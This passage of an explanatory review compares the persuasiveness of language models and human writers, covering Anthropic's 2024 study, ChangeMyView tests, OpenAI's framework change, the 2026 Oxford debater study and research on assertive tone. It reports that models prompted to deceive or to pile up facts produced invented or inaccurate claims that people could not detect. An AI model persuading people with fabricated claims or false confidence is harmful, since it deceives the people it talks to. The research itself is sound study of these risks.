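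The AI messages also worked better on people who already favoured the policy. Someone who started 20 points more favourable moved about 1 point further. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Walsh that effects this small would not "destabilize society", but he worries that messages that mainly reinforce existing views could increase polarisation.

### Anthropic's evaluation of Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a larger set of comparisons, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed opinions, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, for a total of 56. One claim was that governments should regulate emotional AI companions.

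Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length, and each model used four different prompts per claim:

- **Compelling case:** convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- **Expert role-play:** write as an expert in persuasion, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
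- **Logical reasoning:** justify the claim with convincing logic.
- **Deceptive:** make the argument as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and sources.

Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, then read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument. Each model's score was the average change in support across all its arguments, including the deceptive ones. These scores measure attitude change, even though the company wrote in its summary that people "rated" newer models as more persuasive.

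The human arguments produced the largest average shift. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, came second, and the difference between them was not significant. Among both the small and the large models, each generation scored higher than the one before. Most participants either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

Human arguments could still be modestly more persuasive, even though the difference was not significant. Judging by the design, participants read human arguments about 500 times and each model's arguments about 670 times. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the experiment would miss a true gap of 0.12 points about half the time. On a 0–100 scale, that gap would be 2 points, about as large as some of the effects Bai and colleagues measured.

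Anthropic's study had a weak control condition. It had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their answers. People who are certain of a fact have no reason to change their answers, so this control doesn't measure how much answers ordinarily drift on topics like space ethics. A better control would have asked people about the same policy claims twice, with an irrelevant text in between. This matters less for the comparison between AI and human writers, because any drift should affect both equally.

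The deceptive prompt produced the most persuasive arguments. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was false. Claude 3 Opus's near-tie with people therefore depends partly on arguments in which it was free to make things up, and its score would probably be lower without them. But someone using the model to persuade people would choose the prompt that works best, so the average over four prompts understates what that person could achieve.

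### Political consultants

Apart from the propagandists, all these human writers were amateurs. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants to write short messages for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. They gave GPT-4 nearly the same task. In late 2023, 4,955 people answered questions about the issues. All except the control group read messages first.

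GPT-4 beat the consultants by an average of 3.0 points when arguing for the positions and 2.4 points when arguing against them, but the advantage was very uneven.

| Message | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 | < 0.001 |
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Deportation is a good solution | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | 0.35 |
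| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Deportation is not a good solution | −0.1 | 0.95 |

GPT-4's lead over the consultants was significant only for the three right-leaning messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues used message length to check whether the consultants had put less effort into arguments they disagreed with, and found those messages were about as long as the others. But length is a poor measure of effort, and it doesn't show whether a Democrat knows which arguments for deportation work on undecided people. The left-leaning messages are a fairer comparison because the consultants were arguing for their own side, and there GPT-4 roughly matched them.

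That is still a strong result for a model given a one-sentence request. But each entry in the table is based on three messages by consultants, so one unusually good or bad message could change it a lot. Consultants also normally work in teams for weeks, and they write slogans or speeches rather than paragraphs of 8 to 12 sentences.

The experiment mainly tested whether GPT-4 would persuade people better by writing as a partisan of their own party. On average, it was not significantly more persuasive in that role than when it wrote without one.

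### Onlookers' ratings of replies on ChangeMyView

AI writers have done much better in some tests that use ratings. OpenAI built one from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Its models replied to existing posts, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of the models' replies and the original human replies on a five-point scale, in about 3,000 tests.

OpenAI reported each model's result as a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen reply by the model got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply, so the 50th percentile meant parity. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored in the 38th percentile, and o1-mini, from 2024, in the 77th.

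A score at the 77th percentile doesn't mean that o1-mini changes more minds than 77% of people would. The human replies came from a forum and varied greatly in effort, and the evaluators were not the people whose views the replies addressed. The percentile also doesn't measure how much better the replies were, since a model whose replies were all only slightly better than every human reply would score 100.

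OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the safety report on a model from early 2025, describes the model's persuasive abilities as "human-level". From its tests, OpenAI judged that o3-mini's arguments were about as persuasive as human text on the same topics but did not outperform top human writers.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used the same forum but stronger human replies. They took 100 posts, each with a human reply that had changed the poster's mind, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write a competing reply. For each pair, three US crowdworkers chose the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's view. A majority chose the AI reply in 83% of pairs.

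The posters never saw the AI replies, so only the human reply in each pair was known to have persuaded the person it was written for. The AI replies impressed crowdworkers, who Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge could only speculate about what would persuade somebody else. The human replies may also have seemed weaker outside their threads, since posters gave some deltas to comments that came late in an exchange.

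Whether the crowdworkers agreed with a reply seems to have influenced their choices. They agreed with 92 of the AI replies and 66 of the human ones, and when they agreed with only one reply in a pair, they chose it 37 times out of 42. This fits O'Keefe's suspicion that ratings of persuasiveness partly reflect what people already think.

Dönmez and Falenska also used software to classify the social purpose of each text, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out similarity. Human replies that had changed the poster's view conveyed knowledge and pointed out similarity more often than those that hadn't, and more often than the three language models' replies did. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with an opening like the one in the paper's title, but few of the successful human replies did. However, trust may not be why the crowdworkers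 preferred the AI replies, because their preference was about equally strong whichever combination of trust and knowledge the two replies contained.

The results of the two ChangeMyView tests are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's evaluators preferred GPT-3.5 in only 38% of pairings with ordinary human replies, whereas the crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5-turbo in 83% of pairings with successful ones. The versions of the model differ, and scoring each reply is a different task from choosing between two. If changes like these can move the result from 38% to 83%, neither percentage is a good guide to how many posters the model would have persuaded. OpenAI also already offered better models when Dönmez and Falenska used GPT-3.5-turbo in December 2024. They chose it partly because GPT-4's arguments got similar scores from automatic classifiers and cost about fifteen times as much.

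### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI used its test to help decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. In the original version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, and allowed itself to deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards. o3-mini got a medium rating for persuasion, and a high rating would have blocked its release.

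In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three others. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now deals with the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that persuasion isn't even among the new "research categories", which cover risks OpenAI still wants to understand better. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who calls the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. But an AI safety researcher who spoke to the magazine anonymously thought terms of service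 were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is less clearly harmful than help with a chemical or biological attack and harder to test for before release.

The ChangeMyView test supports the anonymous researcher's point about measurement, because a release decision based on it would have depended on what onlookers found convincing. But a company can measure attitude change before release, as Anthropic did in 2024. A better argument for his position is that it is hard to extrapolate from such an experiment to an election, although that also makes the size of the risk uncertain.

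### Pooling the comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. They expressed each difference between AI and human persuaders as Hedges' g:

g = J × (average for AI − average for humans) / pooled standard deviation

J corrects for small samples and is very close to 1 here. Dividing by the standard deviation puts studies with different scales into the same units. A positive g favours AI. The pooled estimate was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, this puts AI half a point ahead, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

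The studies disagreed with one another more than chance would explain. Researchers measure this with I², the percentage of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between studies rather than from sampling error. In its simplest form,

I² = (Q − df) / Q × 100%

where Q adds up the squared distances between each estimate and the pooled one, after dividing each distance by that estimate's standard error, and df is the number of estimates minus one. If all the studies were measuring the same true difference, Q would be around 11 for 12 estimates, and I² would be near zero. Hölbling and colleagues report 76%.

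I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much the true difference varies between studies. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a new study of this kind would usually fall between a g of −0.2 and 0.3. In the same 0–100 example, that range runs from a human lead of about 6 points to an AI lead of about 7. So although the average difference is roughly zero, either AI or human persuaders may do better in some settings.

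The pooled figure also mixes different kinds of evidence. Five of the 12 estimates come from conversations, including debates with GPT-4 that Salvi and colleagues ran. The other seven come from single written messages, but two of these are ratings from a study of pro-vaccination messages by Karinshak and colleagues. The remaining five measure how written arguments affect attitudes or intentions, and three of those come from Bai and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues. The meta-analysis is therefore only partly independent evidence that AI and human writers are about equally persuasive.

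Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why studies disagree by looking at the model, the topic, and whether people could reply. None of these made a significant difference alone. Together, they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. One of its results is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4 once the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe.

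A later survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), since updated to cover work up to October 2025, is more favourable to AI. It concludes that AI systems have "frequently achieved human-level or even superhuman persuasiveness". However, it sorts studies by outcome rather than pooling their effects. It also includes chatbots and personalised messages, so its conclusion covers much more than written arguments.

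The age of the models limits all these comparisons. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025. The newest model in their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appears only in conversations, and the newest that wrote single messages is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anthropic's results suggest that later models would do better, as each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. But those results cover only one company's models, on topics chosen because opinions about them were weakly held, and they don't show how far above the human average the trend would continue.

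## Length, speed and number of claims

In most comparisons of single messages, the AI and human texts were about the same length, and readers didn't see how long either took to write. In a live conversation, a language model can write five times as much as a person and send it almost instantly. Whether this makes the model more persuasive depends on how extra arguments affect readers, which psychologists were already testing in the 1980s.

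### Reading arguments and counting them

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments for the same proposed graduation exam they had used in their 1981 experiment. Students read either three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, and were told that the exam would start the following year or in ten years. One strong argument, which *Top 10 reasons* reproduces, was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, the researchers chose the arguments through a pretest and matched the strong and weak ones on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand.

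When the exam was ten years off, students favoured it more after nine arguments than after three, and argument quality made no difference. When it was a year away, quality mattered and number had no effect of its own. Adding strong arguments increased these students' support, and adding weak ones reduced it.

The experiment's weak arguments help distinguish two reasons why nine strong arguments could persuade a reader better than three. She may weigh each argument, or she may see a long list and assume there must be a good case. Six more weak arguments should make her less persuaded if she weighs them, but more persuaded if she relies on the rule that length implies strength. Wood and colleagues cite this experiment as support for that rule.

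In other experiments, people relied less on the number of arguments. The uninvolved students in Chaiken's study ignored it, perhaps because six arguments didn't seem like many more than two, or because it was easier to judge by whether the administrator was likable or insulting. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes another comparison of nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality. The researchers raised involvement by letting some students vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect on anything they measured.

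Even people who weigh arguments may average their strength rather than add it up. Suppose a reader of the speed-limit argument gives the point about survival 8 out of 10 and a point about quieter streets 2. Adding the scores would raise the case from 8 to 10, but averaging them would lower it to 5. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested these possibilities in four experiments on political and health topics and concluded that weak arguments undermine strong ones. Adding points should therefore help a persuader only if they are nearly as good as the first ones, or if the audience isn't weighing them.

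### Asking models for facts and evidence

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in text conversations. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. (Simon's figure of about 10 points for conversations with 19 models seems to come from this research.)

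The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can." Others asked for storytelling, for appeals to the participant's own moral values, or for deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks people about their experiences and listens without judging. The most effective instruction asked for facts and evidence. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction. These results may not hold for human persuaders, because people might find a sympathetic listener less convincing when it is a machine.

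The researchers also counted claims that someone could fact-check, such as a survival rate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when asked for information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the table, accuracy is the share of claims that an automated fact-checker with web search rated more accurate than not. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

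| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16, in three tests of the most persuasive models |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: further training on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

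Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Conversations with those settings averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all settings. Participants therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims in a maximally persuasive conversation and about one in an average conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information is a key driver of AI persuasion, and estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions. But they randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence can change a reply in many other ways. The third row of the table also fits the conclusion poorly. Choosing replies with a second model increased persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points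 per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain, so the chosen replies must have been better in some other way.

The same experiments also compared a conversation with a single message. Participants who read a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and those who talked to it moved by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved participants by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. Being able to reply may explain the difference, but a seven-exchange conversation probably also contained much more than 200 words of argument.

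### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of these participants talked to a human persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, held between October 2025 and May 2026.

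In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to use facts and evidence.

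The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations over their career. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

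| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each of these leads is the gap between a group and AI's average across all three experiments. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points when compared with only the AI conversations in their own experiment.

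AI led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the best individual persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Each person's estimate was adjusted towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If every persuader were as persuasive as AI, chance alone would produce about 16.

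The debaters may have been at a disadvantage because they are trained to speak rather than type. The platform also disabled pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply, so nobody could use prepared paragraphs. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign would have no reason to impose them on its own staff.

### Slowing the AI down

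The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

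For the restricted version, the researchers delayed each AI reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. The delay was easy to set, but models often ignore an exact word limit, some writing too much and others too little. So each day the researchers gave each model a new target that would bring its overall average back to 51:

next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose that E is 51 words, 40% of the conversations are done, and the model has averaged 60 words. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 27 / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 words in the remaining 60% of conversations, its overall average will be 51.

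This matches the average length but lets individual conversations differ, so an early participant could have met a wordier AI than a late one. The restricted AI averaged 55 words, slightly over target and close to the debaters' 54.

With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead. This fits earlier research on single messages, in which AI and human texts of similar length were about equally persuasive. The result helps explain where AI's advantage comes from, but it is a poor guide to that advantage in practice, because people who use AI to persuade would not choose to slow it down.

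### Was it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that speed and length matter because they let AI fit in more claims. Restricting both cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell the most, each by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by just over half as much, but participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike.

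The ratings are only weak evidence for this account. The restricted AI also persuaded people less, so they may have rated its arguments lower because they were less persuaded, rather than the reverse. Someone who takes length as a sign of strength would also have rated the shorter arguments lower without weighing any of them.

The researchers also plotted the average persuasive effect of 13 groups of conversations against their average number of claims, on a scale where each doubling of claims counts equally. The R-squared was 0.89, which means that differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. But with only 13 averages, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.97, assuming the averages were independent. Averaging also removes nearly all the variation between individuals, so the figure doesn't mean that the number of claims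 explains 89% of why one person changed her mind and another didn't.

A bigger problem is that the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims. The coached debaters provide a way to check whether the number of claims alone could explain the result. The researchers' percentages imply that these debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 after it.

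| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 4.6 |
| Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points | – | −4.2 | −4.1 |

The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters (12 versus 4.6) but was no more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, then at the same gain per doubling, going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6 points. Using the smaller gain per doubling based on the gap between the uncoached debaters and AI still gives about 2.3 points. Both estimates exceed 1.6 points, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the restricted AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

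One possible reason is that humans persuade more with each claim. In a comparison that included the restricted AI, human persuaders came out 1.4 points ahead of AI persuaders that made the same number of claims, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The count also leaves out arguments that contain no facts. It would include "Drivers lose only a minute or two" but not "no shortcut is worth a child's life", and a champion debater may rely on lines like the second more than a model that has been told to use evidence.

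Alternatively, length or speed may matter in its own right. A long reply can state a fact and also explain how it supports the conclusion. A reader who gets the next 300 words immediately after answering has less time to think of objections than one who waits a minute and a half. The researchers tried to statistically separate the effect of length from that of the number of claims, and found that persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. This analysis helps isolate the effect of length but doesn't address speed.

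An experiment could separate the effects of length, speed and number of claims by varying each independently. Some participants would get long replies after a delay, and others would get short replies at once. Some of the long replies would develop two or three facts in depth instead of listing ten. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest reading is that AI's advantage over expert humans in text depends on writing a lot quickly, and that the number of claims is probably part of the reason.

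### What extra claims might do

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims would persuade people better, but don't settle on one. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students apparently did.

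Under the first two explanations, the content of the added points is persuasive. The driver changes her mind because of the survival rate, or because the ninth point is about her daughter's route to school. Under the third, the volume itself is a presentation cue, and she might be persuaded just as much if the extra points were padding. People may use a similar shortcut when they take a chatbot's long answer as a sign of confidence.

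The *Science* study gives some reason to doubt that AI persuades mainly by choosing the right argument for each person. If people differed greatly in which arguments convince them, a model with more information about its audience should choose better ones. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as participants' initial views, their reasons, and in some cases their age and politics, but this increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. However, age and party are a poor guide to the personal circumstances that might make an argument convincing, such as having a daughter who walks to school.

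In the 2026 study, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This difference could arise whether people weigh the claims or count them. People who know little have more to learn from 37 claims, but they are also less able to judge them and so more likely to go by their number.

Petty and Cacioppo's design would be a better test. Researchers could have an AI send either three or thirty arguments, either all strong or all weak, on issues that matter to participants and on issues that don't. If thirty weak arguments persuade people more than three weak ones do, people are responding to the number of arguments. Neither of the two large AI studies varied argument quality in this way.

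### Whether the effects last

Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed from cues to fade faster, so how long the effects last is another clue. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the participants in the first three experiments, and 2,782 answered. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

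AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, so the attitude changes AI produced didn't fade faster. This counts a little against the idea that AI relied more on cues. But both percentages are very uncertain, and the interval for AI runs from 3% to 26%. Comparing restricted and unrestricted AI months later would be more relevant, because the persuader would be the same in both conditions.

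Most of the change from a single conversation disappears within a year, whoever the persuader was. In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so the decline seems to continue well beyond that. The 2026 follow-up was not preregistered, but the decline is far too large for the choice of analysis to explain.

### Donations to charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

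The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to ask strangers for money by typing, which is probably unlike most of the 10,000 conversations in which a canvasser built their skill. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect of either kind of conversation.

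The donation experiment doesn't show whether the volume of text increases donations, because it had no slow, brief version of the AI. In earlier research that the paper cites, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the researchers told the model to focus on what a donation achieves. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including emotional ones it hadn't been told to use. The researchers acknowledge that such uniform ratings may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

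### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The 2026 study also found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the plot of 13 groups, counting only accurate claims lowered the R-squared from 0.89 to 0.75, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. With so few groups, a drop of that size is weak evidence. The near-zero correlation may also partly reflect noisy measurement, especially for human persuaders. If someone makes only three checkable claims, one mistake by the automated fact-checker changes the share of false claims by 33 percentage points.

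The *Science* study tested the effect of falsehood more directly by telling one model to make up its evidence. Persuasion didn't rise, and if anything fell by 0.7 points. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. The result is more useful as a sign that models can become inaccurate without being told to lie, because asking for lots of facts had raised that share by much more.

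People may have weighed the claims carefully rather than just counted them. A reader can weigh an invented survival rate as carefully as a real one, and if she has never seen the true figure, she can't tell them apart during a 14-minute chat. Close reading protects people against obviously weak arguments, like the anecdotes in the 1981 experiment, but a false statistic usually doesn't look weak. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the persuader. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

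## Tone, wording and text formatting

Readers who can't check a claim, such as a survival rate, may judge it partly by how sure the writer sounds. The effect of tone is hard to isolate because writers who try to sound more certain usually also change what they claim. Much of the evidence comes from people judging chatbots' answers to ordinary questions, and only some of it measures whether anyone changed their mind.

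### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and for others to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic.

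Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
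| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at about a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so their 12.5% for cautious answers is probably six answers and their 24.6% for assertive answers is probably 14. With counts this small, assertive answers may not contain more errors than cautious ones. The crowdworkers' figures are more reliable because they cover more than 200 answers per style.

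The instructions changed more than tone, as cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers may have caught more errors in the cautious answers because short answers are easier to check, or because an answer that admits doubt makes people suspicious.

General impressions also affected the crowdworkers' judgments. They marked more factual errors in an answer when Hosking and colleagues showed them one written for a different question, although its facts should have been no worse.

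A separate group's ratings of the answers' overall quality correlated at 0.68 with the ratings of assertiveness. However, the assertiveness raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, so part of the correlation may mean only that people find good answers persuasive.

### The same answer with more or less certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to varying tone alone. They showed 179 people answers from three language models, including GPT-3.5, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions.

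The researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34 words. The briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Different people saw the same question with different versions of the response, so the researchers could compare reactions to the same answer.

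People's confidence rose with each step in wording from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, with moderate evidence that the two were equal.

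The models' internal probabilities were much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only about 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations, written without any instruction about certainty. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

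Relying on tone can be reasonable. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a model instructed to persuade people may not express uncertainty when its evidence is weak.

These results concern trust in answers, mostly to questions that participants couldn't have answered well alone. They chose the model's answer to the exam questions 82% of the time. The findings probably apply best to unfamiliar factual claims within an argument. For example, a confident tone might convince a driver that lower speed limits save lives without changing her view that the delay isn't worth it.

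### How chatbot rankings adjust for formatting

The largest body of evidence on formatting comes from public rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a method that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

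The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

If the strengths are equal, each model should win half the votes. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Style control also measures how the two answers in each vote differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. It calculates each difference as a proportion:

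difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

LMSYS measures length in tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. A 20-token gap counts as a difference of about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalises the differences so that their effects are comparable.

The new regression adds these four differences, z, each multiplied by a coefficient, γ:

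P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model's answers vary in length and formatting. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the regression attributes the additional wins to length. The estimated coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

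Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead in strength of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If A's answers are always one normalised unit longer, length accounts for 0.249 of that lead. If A also uses one unit more of each kind of formatting, the formatting accounts for another 0.074.

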